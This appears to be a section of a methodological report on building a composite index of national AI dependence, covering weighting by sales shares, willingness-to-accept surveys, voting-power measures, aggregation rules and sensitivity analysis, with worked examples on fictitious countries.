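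In a hypothetical economy, two sectors have sales equal to 30% and 5% of GDP. If each loses 10% of its productivity without AI, the first loss costs 3% of GDP and the second 0.5%. A percentage point of lost productivity in the first sector therefore gets six times the weight of one in the second. The index's builder doesn't choose this ratio, because it follows from the sectors' sales.

Baqaee (2021), in *Macroeconomics as Explicitly Aggregated Microeconomics*, explains why such a simple rule works. In competitive markets, what firms spend on an input shows how much it contributes to their output. These markets also use resources efficiently, so reallocating them after a small shock makes almost no difference to total output. The rule uses sales rather than value added because other sectors buy part of a sector's output and suffer too if that sector becomes less productive. The ratios can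 therefore sum to more than 1.

The theorem applies to productivity, meaning output from given inputs. The hospital department's immediate loss of 40% fits the formula, because its staff hadn't changed. By the time its loss had fallen to 10%, the department had hired people who could have worked elsewhere, so using that figure would understate the loss to the economy.

The AI company Anthropic has applied the theorem to the gains from AI. Its Economic Index report of January 2026 weights the time saved on each task by the task's share of wages, and estimates that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over a decade. The two-sector example, which applies the theorem to the losses from withdrawing AI, is an illustration and not a published result.

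### Inputs that are hard to replace

The theorem is exact only for very small changes. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, compare Walmart with electricity production, each of which has sales of roughly 4% of US GDP. Hulten's theorem gives them equal weight, but a large loss of electricity would do far more damage, because people can shop elsewhere more easily than they can do without power. When electricity becomes scarce, its price jumps and its sales rise relative to GDP. Baqaee and Farhi's correction takes account of this rise, and for a single shock it amounts to using the average of the old and new ratios:

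loss of total output ≈ (ratio before + ratio after) / 2 × sector's productivity loss

For the oil shocks of the 1970s, the correction raised the estimated loss from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output.

Nobody can observe the ratio after a withdrawal that hasn't happened, so a builder would need a model. In one of Baqaee and Farhi's simplest models, each sector makes a different good, and an elasticity of substitution describes how easily people can replace one good with another. An elasticity of 0.5 means that if a good's relative price rises by 10%, people cut their relative use of it by only about 5%. Suppose this is the elasticity for the invented sector with a ratio of 0.05. If workers can't change sectors, then:

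total output = 1 / (0.95 + 0.05 / share of the sector's productivity that remains)

The table compares the simple rule with this model, and with a version in which workers can move to wherever they are most useful.

| Productivity loss in the small sector | Loss of total output, simple rule | Workers can't move | Workers can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 4.8% | 4.0% |
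| 90% | 4.5% | 31.0% | 18.6% |

The simple rule works for a 10% loss of AI but is useless for a 90% loss. No fixed weight can suit both a partial outage and a complete withdrawal, so the builder has to specify how large a withdrawal the index assumes. The weights also depend on the time horizon. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) treats Hulten's theorem as a long-run result that holds once the economy has fully adjusted. Losses would probably be worse in the first weeks.

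These figures depend heavily on the assumed elasticity. If it is 0.2 instead of 0.5, and workers can't move, a 50% loss in the small sector reduces total output by 13%. Anyone building the index would need an elasticity estimate for each sector that relies on AI, and should publish a range if the estimates are poor.

Weights based on estimates of what AI adds could understate the damage from losing it. When Anthropic assumed an elasticity of 0.5 between the tasks within a job, its estimated gain fell from 1.8 to between 0.7 and 0.9 percentage points a year, because the tasks that AI doesn't speed up hold back the rest. The same assumption makes the damage from losing AI larger, so a country that gained modestly from adopting AI could still lose a great deal if it were withdrawn.

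Sales can also be the wrong weights for small shocks if markets are inefficient. Baqaee gives monopoly pricing as one cause, since a firm's spending on an overpriced input no longer matches what the input contributes. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) adds a second cause, poor information combined with costly debt, which can give a sector with small sales a large effect on welfare. Three companies supply most of the language models that businesses build on, so this market is probably not perfectly competitive.

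### A precedent from minerals

The US government has already switched one of its risk assessments from normalised indicators to estimated losses. The US Geological Survey advises on which minerals belong on the official list of critical minerals. Its 2022 assessment relied on indicators such as import dependence and the concentration of world production. Its 2025 assessment, *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals* (Nassar, Pineault and colleagues, 2025), instead estimated how much GDP the country would lose in more than 1,200 scenarios covering 84 mineral commodities.

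In each scenario, one country cuts off its supply of one mineral to the United States for a year. The model works out the new price and how much of the mineral other producers can provide. It then traces the shortage through 402 industries and adds up the lost value. Nassar and colleagues multiply each loss by the scenario's probability, and recommend listing a mineral if its expected loss exceeds $2 million a year. They also kept a non-monetary criterion, under which a mineral below the threshold still qualifies if it has only one domestic producer.

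A similar model could estimate what happens if an AI supplier fails, with AI services in place of minerals, but somebody would have to supply the probabilities. Suppose that a one-day failure of a major supplier would cost a country $1 billion and has a 90% chance of happening in a given year. A year without any AI would cost $300 billion and has a 0.2% chance. The expected losses are $0.9 billion and $0.6 billion, so the one-day failure looks like the bigger problem. If the chance of a year without AI is instead 0.5%, its expected loss is $1.5 billion and the order reverses. It is hard to see what evidence could distinguish 0.2% from 0.5% for something that has never happened.

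Expected losses can also sound reassuring. When the Department of the Interior published the draft minerals list, it pointed out that its figures may look small next to a $29 trillion economy but that an actual disruption would cost far more. A builder can avoid most of this problem by publishing the loss in each scenario separately. The builder needs probabilities only to combine the losses from different scenarios, such as a day's outage and a year's withdrawal.

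### What people would accept to give up AI

Sales are a poor guide to services that cost users little or nothing. Worldwide consumer revenue from generative AI was about $14.2 billion in 2025, equal to 0.05% of US GDP. If AI were counted as its own sector, Hulten's theorem would give it almost no weight.

Economists get around this by asking people how much money they would accept to go without a service. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni, 2018) proposed doing this for many goods, and compared the answers with those from experiments in which people had to give up Facebook to get paid. The published study, by Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, put the median amount at $17,530 a year for search engines, $8,414 for email and $3,648 for digital maps, according to MIT Sloan's *Calculating economic well-being in the Information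 Age* (2019).

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) applied the method to AI chatbots. They asked American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. Plotting the share who refuse at each price gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average valuation.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
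|---|---|---|
| Average compensation for one month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median compensation for one month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Adult users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Value to all users, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that the total had reached $183 billion by July 2026, although the average user's valuation had fallen slightly since March. The total can therefore grow because more people use AI, even if the typical user becomes no more dependent on it.

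Half of users would give up chatbots for a month for the price of a cheap lunch, but a minority value AI so highly that the average is nearly eleven times the median. In March 2026, 12% refused even $500. The calculation stops at $500, so the true average is probably higher.

An index could use such valuations as weights. Suppose people wanted $60 a month to go without AI in healthcare and $20 to go without it in banking. Healthcare would then get three times the weight. The answers would be of little use unless respondents knew where AI was in use, and a patient may never learn that an AI system read their scan. Brynjolfsson and colleagues similarly note that respondents may not fully consider AI built into search results and customer service.

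A more serious problem is that each person imagines losing the service alone. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, show that this can mislead. In an earlier version of their experiment, summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute, college students wanted $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while others stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone to leave, themselves included. Something similar could be true of AI where people use it mainly to keep up with rivals, for example to write job applications. In a hospital, individual answers would instead understate the loss, because colleagues could no longer cover for each other if they all lost AI. A survey for a dependence index should therefore ask about everyone losing AI at once.

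The estimates also cover only a month without AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues think people might want more than twelve times the monthly sum to give it up for a year. They also leave out any loss of expertise. A person who has forgotten how to do a job without AI may not realise it, and so wouldn't ask for compensation for it.

### Learning the weights from outages

If enough organisations lose AI at the same time, the builder can estimate which features made the losses worse. This requires a regression:

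observed loss = constant + (coefficient 1 × use) + (coefficient 2 × missing fallback) + error

The coefficients are outcome-based weights. As an invented example, suppose data from 60 hospitals in the same outage gave a constant of 2 and coefficients of 0.1 for use and 0.3 for missing fallback. One point of missing fallback would then add as much to the loss as three points of use. A hospital with fictitious country A's scores would lose 20% of its output, one with B's scores 22%, and one with C's 30%.

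Withdrawal loss can't be one of the regression's predictors, because it is the outcome. The method is most useful for estimating withdrawal loss in places that haven't had an outage, using indicators that auditors can measure at any time. These can again include AI use, with a weight that depends on how well it predicts losses.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran a regression of this kind on their users' valuations. The median valuation was $36.90 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent users, and $9.10 a month higher for people who used AI for work than for those who didn't. These are correlations with how much users value AI, which isn't the same as how much output would be lost without it.

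To derive weights from actual losses, the builder needs indicators from before the outage, losses measured in the same way everywhere, and organisations that differ in their fallbacks. By Dawes's rule of thumb of 15 to 20 cases per variable, three indicators would need at least 45 cases. Each of the access-loss studies covers a narrow group, and a ban in one country provides only one case for a comparison between countries. Hospitals that maintain fallbacks may also be better managed, and the regression's estimate for fallbacks would then include the effects of good management.

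The weights would also depend on which loss the builder measures, and for how long. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant overall effect on output in the four working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, so a regression on their data might have given every indicator a weight near zero. Bonabi and colleagues studied a longer window and found that the main effect was on productivity for beginners, and on learning new languages and sharing knowledge for experienced developers. An index based on lost output would therefore rate a firm full of beginners as more dependent, while an index based on lost learning might give the higher rating to a firm of experienced developers, and neither would detect skills that take ten years to disappear.

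### Influence under a decision rule

Money doesn't measure control. The welfare office could take back its decision at almost no cost, so every method so far would give its loss of control a weight close to zero.

Political scientists and economists derive weights for influence differently, starting from the rules for making a decision. In the measure that Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954, members join a coalition one by one, in every possible order. The member whose arrival makes the coalition a winning one is pivotal, and a member's power is the share of orders in which that member is pivotal. John Banzhaf's measure, published in 1965, counts the winning coalitions in which a member is critical, meaning that the coalition would lose without that member.

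Suppose a bank approves loans by points. An AI system's approval is worth 3 points, and the approval of each of two loan officers is worth 2. The AI system always holds 43% of the points, but its power depends on how many points a loan needs:

| Points needed | AI's power (Banzhaf) | AI's power (Shapley–Shubik) | Each officer's power (Banzhaf) | Each officer's power (Shapley–Shubik) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
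| 4 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 20% | 17% |

If a loan needs 4 points, any two of the three can approve it, so all three have equal power. If it needs 5, the AI system and either officer can approve it, but the two officers can't approve it without the system. The system is then critical in all three winning coalitions and each officer is critical in one, so the system's Banzhaf share is three fifths and each officer's is one fifth.

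The bank is an illustration, but the power measures would fit well with the coalition counts in the committee example. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions. The bank would meet such a requirement under both rules, since every winning coalition includes at least one officer. But the officers have much less influence under the second rule, as the power measures show.

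Both measures describe formal power, which comes from the voting rule and not from how the officers actually vote. If the officers approve whatever the AI system approves, the system decides every loan under either rule, and only something like planted errors would reveal this. The two measures also differ slightly in the second row, because Banzhaf's treats all combinations of votes as equally likely, while Shapley and Shubik's treats all orders of joining as equally likely. The builder of the index must therefore choose between them, but this choice is small compared with picking weights freely.

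The larger gap is in weighting different kinds of decisions against each other. A country's index of lost control would have to combine loan approvals, court sentences, hiring and military targeting, and a voting rule doesn't show how much each one matters. Weighting decisions by the number of people they affect would count a loan refusal the same as a prison sentence, so this part of the index still needs a public judgement about which decisions people most want to keep control of.

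## Combining the parts: averages, geometric means and worst cases

An index needs a rule for combining its parts as well as weights. Rules differ in compensability, which is how far a good score on one indicator can offset a bad score on another. In a weighted average, a country can make up for any bad score with good scores elsewhere, at a fixed rate. Someone who thinks a country without fallbacks is in trouble even if it would lose little output needs a different rule.

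### One formula for several averages

Most of the common rules are special cases of the generalised mean:

index = (w1 × x1^p + w2 × x2^p + …)^(1/p)

The x values are the scores, the weights add up to 1, and the exponent p sets the compensability. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary (arithmetic) average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which for three equally weighted scores is the cube root of their product. With p = −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

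Da Silva Vieira and colleagues give the trade-off rate that the formula implies:

points of indicator 2 that offset one lost point of indicator 1 = (w1 / w2) × (x2 / x1)^(1 − p)

In an arithmetic average, only the weights affect this rate. If p is below 1, the scores matter too, and the lower a score gets, the more it takes to offset a further fall. Country C shows the difference. On the reversed scale of retained control, it has 80 for withdrawal loss and 20 for missing fallback. With equal weights, the rates for small changes are:

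| Rule | p | Points on withdrawal loss that offset one lost point on fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 1 |
| In between | 0.5 | 2 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 4 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 16 |
| Minimum | −∞ | No amount is enough |

### Which end of the scale is bad

These rules are usually meant for indices of good things, such as wellbeing. A builder who applies them directly to dependence scores, where high is bad, gets the opposite of the intended effect. The table gives the results for the three fictitious countries, using all three indicators and equal weights:

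| Rule | Applied to dependence scores (A / B / C) | Applied to retained control, then converted back (A / B / C) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 50 / 50 / 46.7 | 50 / 50 / 46.7 |
| Geometric mean | 43.3 / 50 / 40 | 63.4 / 50 / 54.2 |
| Harmonic mean | 38.6 / 50 / 34.3 | 76.7 / 50 / 62.1 |
| Minimum | 30 / 50 / 20 | 90 / 50 / 80 |

A's dependence scores are 90, 30 and 30, and their geometric mean is 43.3. Its scores for retained control are 10, 70 and 70, and their geometric mean is 36.6. Subtracting this from 100 gives a dependence score of 63.4. Both calculations use geometric means of the same data with the same weights, yet B is the most dependent country in one and the least dependent in the other.

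Any generalised mean with p below 1 is pulled towards the lowest scores. On the scale of retained control, a low score means high dependence, so near-total dependence in one domain raises the index a lot. Averaging dependence scores instead lets low dependence in one domain offset high dependence in the others. For example, a country with dependence scores of 100, 100 and 0 would have a geometric mean of 0, the same as a country that doesn't depend on AI at all.

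A builder can also keep the dependence scale and choose an exponent above 1, which pulls the result towards the highest scores. The United Nations' proposed Multidimensional Vulnerability Index, on which 100 means most vulnerable, does this with p = 2. It takes the square root of the average of the squared scores, as freerangestats.info's *The UN's proposed Multidimensional Vulnerability Index* (2023) explains. This rule gives A 57.4, C 52.9 and B 50, the same order as the geometric mean of retained control.

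Multiplying scores for which higher means worse is correct when two conditions do harm only in combination. The probability of an outage and the damage it would do are an example, because neither matters if the other is zero. Withdrawal loss and missing fallbacks fit this pattern only partly, if at all. A country that would lose nothing without AI may not need fallbacks, but one that would lose half its output is in trouble even if every essential function has a tested fallback.

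### The dispute over the Human Development Index

The Human Development Index switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010. Klugman and Kovacevic (2011) defend the change in *Measuring Wellbeing*. They were the director and the head of statistics of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) office that produces the index, but they wrote in their own names. They argue that people need at least a basic level of health, education and income to benefit from the other two. Schooling, for example, is of little use to someone who is starving. They regard the geometric mean as a compromise between letting a high score on one dimension fully make up for a low score on another and not letting it do so at all.

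*Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) calculates that, under the index's new formula, an extra $0.51 of income per person would offset the loss of one year of life expectancy in Zimbabwe, compared with about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's average income by 52 cents and shortened average lives by a year would therefore have improved its index. New goalposts alone would not have lowered the value of longevity this much, and Ravallion attributes the drop to the geometric mean.

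Zimbabwe's national income was $176 per person and the low goalpost was $163, so its income score was about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A few extra cents would raise such a low score by a noticeable percentage, and a geometric mean depends on percentage changes in each score. Longer lives would have done little to raise the combined score. *Recasting Human Development Measures* (Anand, 2018) cites Ravallion's calculation that Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to catch up with the next-lowest country.

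Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at the UNDP office, replied that the index measures people's capabilities and doesn't put a value on life. In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, he points out that any rule that limits compensation gives priority to whatever a country has least of. He adds that the change lowered sub-Saharan Africa's average only from 64.1% to 62.3% of the world's. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answers that Rodríguez can't dismiss trade-offs as irrelevant while criticising the old formula for keeping them constant. Ravallion prefers an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which limits compensation by transforming each score before averaging. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* concludes that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs but the Human Development Index gives more sensible rankings.

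Anand wants to return to the arithmetic mean so that an extra year of life counts the same in a poor country as in a rich one. Fleurbaey (2018) disagrees in *On Human Development Indicators*, arguing that an extra year is worth more to people who can spend it in better conditions. Fleurbaey would give poor countries priority when adding up benefits across countries, not in each country's own score. The UNDP has kept the geometric mean. According to its *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), it uses an arithmetic mean only for the two schooling indicators, which it treats as substitutes.

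Fleurbaey's case for limited compensation is convincing, but an index of AI dependence could easily run into the Zimbabwe problem. Suppose a country has tested fallbacks for 1% of its essential functions and would lose 20% of its output without AI. Its two scores for retained control are 1 and 80, and their geometric mean is 8.9. If it tests fallbacks for another 1% of functions, the share of output it would lose without AI could rise from 20% to 60% without changing the index, because 2 × 40 equals 1 × 80.

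A country with no tested fallbacks would get the maximum dependence score of 100, whatever its withdrawal loss. Fleurbaey accepts such a result if the zero point marks a level so catastrophic that nothing else matters. Having no tested fallbacks is hardly catastrophic for a country that would lose little without AI. With an exponent of 0.5, a country with retained control of 80 on one part and 0 on the other would score 80 for dependence instead of 100, and reducing its withdrawal loss would still lower its score.

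### Units and zero points

Klugman and Kovacevic also prefer the geometric mean because multiplying an indicator by a constant doesn't change the ranking. Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, studied this property in general. Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, illustrates it with Dutch pollution data:

| | 1980 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide (kg per hectare) | 210 | 200 |
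| Phosphorus (kilotons) | 306 | 310 |
| Arithmetic mean | 258 | 255 |
| Arithmetic mean, phosphorus in a unit ten times smaller | 1,635 | 1,650 |
| Geometric mean | 253.5 | 249.0 |
| Geometric mean, phosphorus in a unit ten times smaller | 801.6 | 787.4 |

Both pollutants are measured on a ratio scale, so zero is fixed but the unit is a convention. The arithmetic mean rose or fell depending on the unit, because a smaller unit makes the phosphorus figures larger and gives their changes more weight. The geometric mean fell whichever unit was used, since changing the unit multiplies the results for both years by the same factor. If each variable's zero is also a convention, as it is for temperature in Celsius, an index can be independent of these conventions only if it uses one variable and ignores the rest.

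Welsch considers the geometric mean relatively prudent because it limits substitution. It does so when higher values are better, but higher pollution is worse, so the geometric mean lets a low load of one pollutant offset a very high load of another. A place with pollutant loads of 1 and 400 would score 20, while one with loads of 100 each would score 100.

In an index of AI dependence, the same difficulty would affect indicators such as hours needed to restore a service or tasks handed to AI agents. Fixed goalposts remove the units, so a score is the same whether the builder counts hours or minutes. But the choice of goalposts still matters, especially for a geometric mean of retained control, because the upper goalpost for dependence becomes the zero point for retained control.

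Countries B and C show how sensitive the geometric mean is to the choice of goalposts. If the builder drops the use indicator and sets all goalposts at 0% and 100%, the geometric mean of retained control gives dependence scores of 50 for B and 60 for C. Lowering the upper goalpost for withdrawal loss to 50% leaves B with no retained control on that indicator, so its dependence score rises to 100, while C's rises only to 65.4.

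### Worst cases and majority comparisons

The worst-case rule, which scores each country by its highest dependence on any indicator, ranks A as the most dependent, followed by C and then B. If the builder drops the use indicator, C becomes the most dependent with a score of 80, followed by B with 50 and A with 30.

Another advantage of the rule is that splitting missing fallback into two identical indicators would not change any score. However, the rule ignores most of the data. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which applies the generalised mean to AI capabilities, objects that the minimum changes only when the weakest domain improves. Similarly, even if A eliminated its withdrawal loss and restored every fallback, its worst-case score would stay at 90 because of its heavy use. A single measurement error can also determine a country's score, and each added indicator can raise the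 score but never lower it.

Pairwise majority comparison uses only the order of the countries on each indicator. B is more dependent than A on withdrawal loss and missing fallback, so it beats A by two indicators to one. B also beats C on use and withdrawal loss, and A beats C on the same two. The ranking from most to least dependent is therefore B, A, C. This method needs no goalposts, and the only weighting here is that each indicator counts once.

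Its weakness is that it ignores how large the differences are. C would come last even if it had no fallbacks at all. Majorities can also form a cycle, as in Welsch's invented example of three pollutants over three periods:

| Period | Pollutant 1 | Pollutant 2 | Pollutant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Two of the three pollutants rise from period 1 to period 2, and two rise from period 2 to period 3, but two are lower in period 3 than in period 1. Judged by what most pollutants do, pollution rises at each step but falls overall. An index meant to detect a gradual loss of control can't use a method that allows this.

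### How much the rule changes rankings

In the comparison of 17 methods by da Silva Vieira and colleagues, 13 of the 16 alternatives had a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.99 with the equally weighted arithmetic mean. These are some of their results:

| Method | Rank correlation with the arithmetic mean |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.97 |
| Pairwise majority methods | 0.95 |
| Weighted average with unequal weights | 0.92 |
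| Minimum | 0.88 |
| PROMETHEE, which compares pairs by the size of their differences | 0.75 |
| Benefit of the doubt | 0.56 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.55 |

Replacing the arithmetic mean with the minimum changed every country's rank, but never by more than two places. Part of PROMETHEE's low correlation comes from its unequal weights, since it correlates at 0.90 with an average that uses the same weights. Differences in correlation of less than about 0.1 mean little with only ten countries.

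Countries with uneven scores can change rank more than the correlations suggest. The country with the worst environmental record but good social scores came sixth under the pairwise majority methods, and ninth or tenth under most methods that take the size of the scores into account. The data are also invented, so they can't show how much the rule matters in practice. In one AI governance ranking, using geometric means changed the results more than any other choice tested.

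Da Silva Vieira and colleagues advise builders to recompute the ranking with a series of exponents from 1 down to the minimum, keeping the weights fixed. Builders should also compare a balanced profile with a polarised one that has the same average. For example, retained control scores of 50 and 50 have the same average as scores of 100 and 0. The polarised country scores 50 under the arithmetic mean, 25 with an exponent of 0.5, and 0 under the geometric mean.

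If the rankings barely change under different rules, the builder should use the simplest transparent rule. If they change a lot, the builder should publish ranges or groups of countries, give a reason for the chosen rule, and keep the dashboard next to the index. The second case clearly applies to the three fictitious countries, because B falls from a tie for first place under the arithmetic mean to last place under the geometric mean of retained control.

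### If losses spread between domains

Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of influence spread between the economy, culture and the state. If they are right, averaging understates the danger of losing control in one domain, because good scores in the others may not last.

The worst-case rule may seem the obvious choice, and da Silva Vieira and colleagues mention a precedent from agronomy, where the scarcest nutrient limits a crop's growth regardless of the others. But a missing nutrient limits the crop immediately, whereas a loss of control might spread slowly or only in part. A simple model can represent this. Suppose that every domain eventually moves a share s of the way towards the score of the worst domain. The average after the spread is then:

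index = (1 − s) × average score + s × worst score

This is the arithmetic mean when s = 0 and the worst-case rule when s = 1. If, for example, the three countries' numbers are lost-control scores for the economy, culture and the state, country A has 90 for the economy and 30 for each of the others. With s = 0.25, A's other two scores rise to 45 and its index is 60. C's index is 55, and B's stays at 50 because no domain is worse than the rest.

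Estimating s requires separate scores for each domain over many years. Researchers would have to check whether, after people lose control in one domain, control in the others declines faster than in similar countries where people kept it. They would also need to rule out a common cause, since cheaper AI could weaken control in every domain at once, which would look like spread. The best evidence would probably come from countries that automated the same domain at different times for unrelated reasons. The rate may also depend on the direction of spread. If economic power leads to political influence more easily than the reverse, for example, a single s would be too crude.

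A rough estimate might still be enough to rank countries. In the example, A ranks above B for any s above 0, and C overtakes B once s exceeds 0.1. To rank B and C, researchers would only need to know whether more than a tenth of the gap between domains eventually closes.

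## Testing how far the result depends on the choices

Some comparisons between countries come out the same whatever weights the builder picks, so it makes sense to find these before testing anything else. One country dominates another if it scores at least as high on every indicator and higher on at least one. For example, if the dependence index uses only withdrawal loss and missing fallback, and Country B scores 50 on both while Country A scores 30 on both, then B is more dependent than A under any weights. Using another kind of average, or changing the minimum and maximum used to rescale each indicator, doesn't change this ranking as long as higher scores still raise the index.

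With use back in the index, no country dominates another, because A scores highest on use, B on withdrawal loss and C on missing fallback. Suppose a fourth country, D, scores 60, 55 and 60 on these three measures. D dominates B, but not A, which uses AI more, or C, which has fewer fallbacks. The result is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs of countries unranked.

Dominance becomes rare as the number of indicators grows. With n unrelated indicators, the chance that one of two countries dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)^n, which is 25% for three indicators and 0.2% for ten. The chance is higher if the indicators tend to rise together.

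### Agreeing on limits instead of weights

*Rank robustness of composite indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2009) uses a less demanding test, which counts a comparison as robust if no weights within a given set reverse it. In Human Development Index data, the paper finds that some country rankings hold under any change of weights and others are fragile.

Somebody has to choose the set. *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness* assumes that people have agreed on a minimum and a maximum weight for each component, which is surely easier than agreeing on exact weights. For the three countries, suppose people agree that use should get at most 0.3, withdrawal loss at least 0.4 and missing fallback at most 0.4. In a weighted average, the gap between two countries changes linearly with the weights, so the builder needs to check only the corners of the permitted set:

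| Weights (use / withdrawal loss / missing fallback) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 / 0 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.3 / 0.7 / 0 | 48 | 50 | 26 |
| 0.3 / 0.4 / 0.3 | 48 | 50 | 44 |
| 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.4 | 42 | 50 | 48 |
| 0 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 30 | 50 | 44 |

B scores highest at every corner, so it is the most dependent country under all the permitted weights. A and C swap places depending on the weights, so the builder should not rank one above the other. The result depends on the limits. If the limits allowed a weight of 0.4 on use, A could score 54 and rank first.

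### Simulating all possible weights

If people can't agree on limits either, the builder can draw thousands of sets of weights at random and count how often each country takes each place. To make every set of three weights equally likely, a computer picks two random points on a line of length 1 and uses the lengths of the three pieces as weights. With only three countries, it's also possible to calculate the shares exactly:

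| Country | Most dependent | Second | Least dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39.8% | 23.1% | 37.0% |
| B | 29.6% | 58.8% | 11.6% |
| C | 30.6% | 18.1% | 51.4% |

Country A comes first most often, but it comes last almost as often. Country B comes first least often, yet it scores higher than A under 55.6% of the weights and higher than C under 62.5%. Counting first places gives the order A, C, B, while comparing the countries in pairs gives B, A, C, so these results don't justify any ranking.

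Each percentage is the share of possible weightings under which a country comes first, not the probability that the country is the most dependent. The percentages also rest on the assumption that all weightings are equally plausible, and they depend on how the builder divides up the indicators. If the builder splits missing fallback into two indicators with identical scores, C comes first in 57.7% of weightings instead of 30.6%.

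An index with many indicators also tends to look more stable in this test, even if its weights are no better justified. Across random weights, the standard deviation of a country's index equals the standard deviation of its indicator scores divided by √(n + 1), where n is the number of indicators. For A, this is 14 points. With 38 indicators and the same spread of scores, it would be less than 5 points.

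### Varying all the choices at once

Weights are only one of the builder's choices. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment*, proposed testing the choices together while the index is still under construction. The procedure has five steps:

1. List every choice that someone could reasonably have made differently, such as the indicators, the treatment of missing data, the goalposts, the weights and the aggregation rule.
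2. Give each choice a distribution. The arithmetic and geometric means might each get a probability of one half, and a weight might vary evenly between 0.3 and 0.5.
3. Draw one option for every choice at random, recompute the whole index, and repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report an interval for each country, for example the range that contains the middle 95% of its ranks.
5. Work out how much of the variation comes from each choice.

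The first four steps are uncertainty analysis and the last is sensitivity analysis. Sensitivity analysis uses two measures:

first-order effect = variance of the average result across the options for one choice / total variance

total effect = average variance that remains when all the other choices are fixed / total variance

The first-order effect is the statistic Paruolo and colleagues use to measure effective importance, applied here to the builder's choices instead of the indicators. They note that their use needs only the published scores, while a full analysis requires explicitly modeling every source of uncertainty.

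The total effect also includes interactions, in which the effect of one choice depends on another. Many index builders miss these because they change one choice at a time and then change it back. Countries B and C show how much interactions can matter. The index again leaves out use, weights the other two indicators equally, and applies the geometric mean to retained control.

| Aggregation rule | Upper goalpost for withdrawal loss | B | C | C minus B |
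|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | 100% | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Arithmetic mean | 50% | 75 | 60 | −15 |
| Geometric mean | 50% | 100 | 65.4 | −34.6 |

If only one of the first row's choices is changed, the geometric mean puts C ahead by 10 points and the lower goalpost puts B ahead by 15. Making both changes puts B ahead by 34.6 points, rather than the 5 that adding the separate effects would suggest, because the geometric mean is so sensitive to B's zero for retained control on withdrawal loss.

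If all four combinations are equally likely, the gap has a variance of 283. The average gap is −7.5 with the arithmetic mean and −12.3 with the geometric mean, so the aggregation rule has a first-order effect of 2%. The goalpost has a first-order effect of 79%, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 19%. The total effects are 21% for the rule and 98% for the goalpost. The rule's first-order effect alone understates its importance, because switching the rule moves the gap by almost 20 points with the lower goalpost.

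With more choices, a computer estimates both measures from random draws. A common method adds two to the number of choices and multiplies the result by the number of draws, so six choices and 1,000 draws require 8,000 versions of the index. Computing them takes very little time for an index with a few dozen countries.

*Maritime Connectivity Vulnerability Index* (2026), which covers shipping links in 185 economies, varies the weights, the data and the normalisation method together in 1,000 simulations. The weights account for 83% of the uncertainty in ranks, noise in the data for 16% and normalisation for less than 1%. But the total uncertainty is small. The 95% interval for an economy's rank is 12.2 places wide on average, and every simulated ranking correlates above 0.95 with the original. Two of the index's dimensions correlate at 0.964, so moving weight between them can hardly change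 the ranking.

How much the weights seem to matter also depends on how far the builder varies them. In *The Sentience Readiness Index*, moving the weights by five percentage points changes little, but a more extreme reweighting moves 10 of the 31 jurisdictions to a different tier. The builder should therefore base the ranges tested on actual disagreement, such as the spread of answers in a survey or the gap between two expert panels.

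### The audit of the Global Index on Responsible AI

The 2026 edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI ranks 135 countries. Adeleke and colleagues audited it by varying several choices at once. They combined seven ways of normalising the data with three sets of weights (the official 60/10/30, equal and random) and two aggregation rules (the arithmetic and the geometric mean), which gave 42 models. They added four rankings that use only countries' ranks on the indicators, and one that uses the Copeland rule, which compares countries in pairs.

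The audit orders the choices by how much they moved the ranks, though it doesn't divide up the variance among them. Switching between linear normalisation methods mattered least, as long as the auditors kept the arithmetic mean. The weights mattered more, then the methods based on ranks, and the Copeland rule and the geometric mean mattered most. The geometric mean had an especially strong effect when combined with equal weights, and tests that changed one choice at a time would have missed this interaction.

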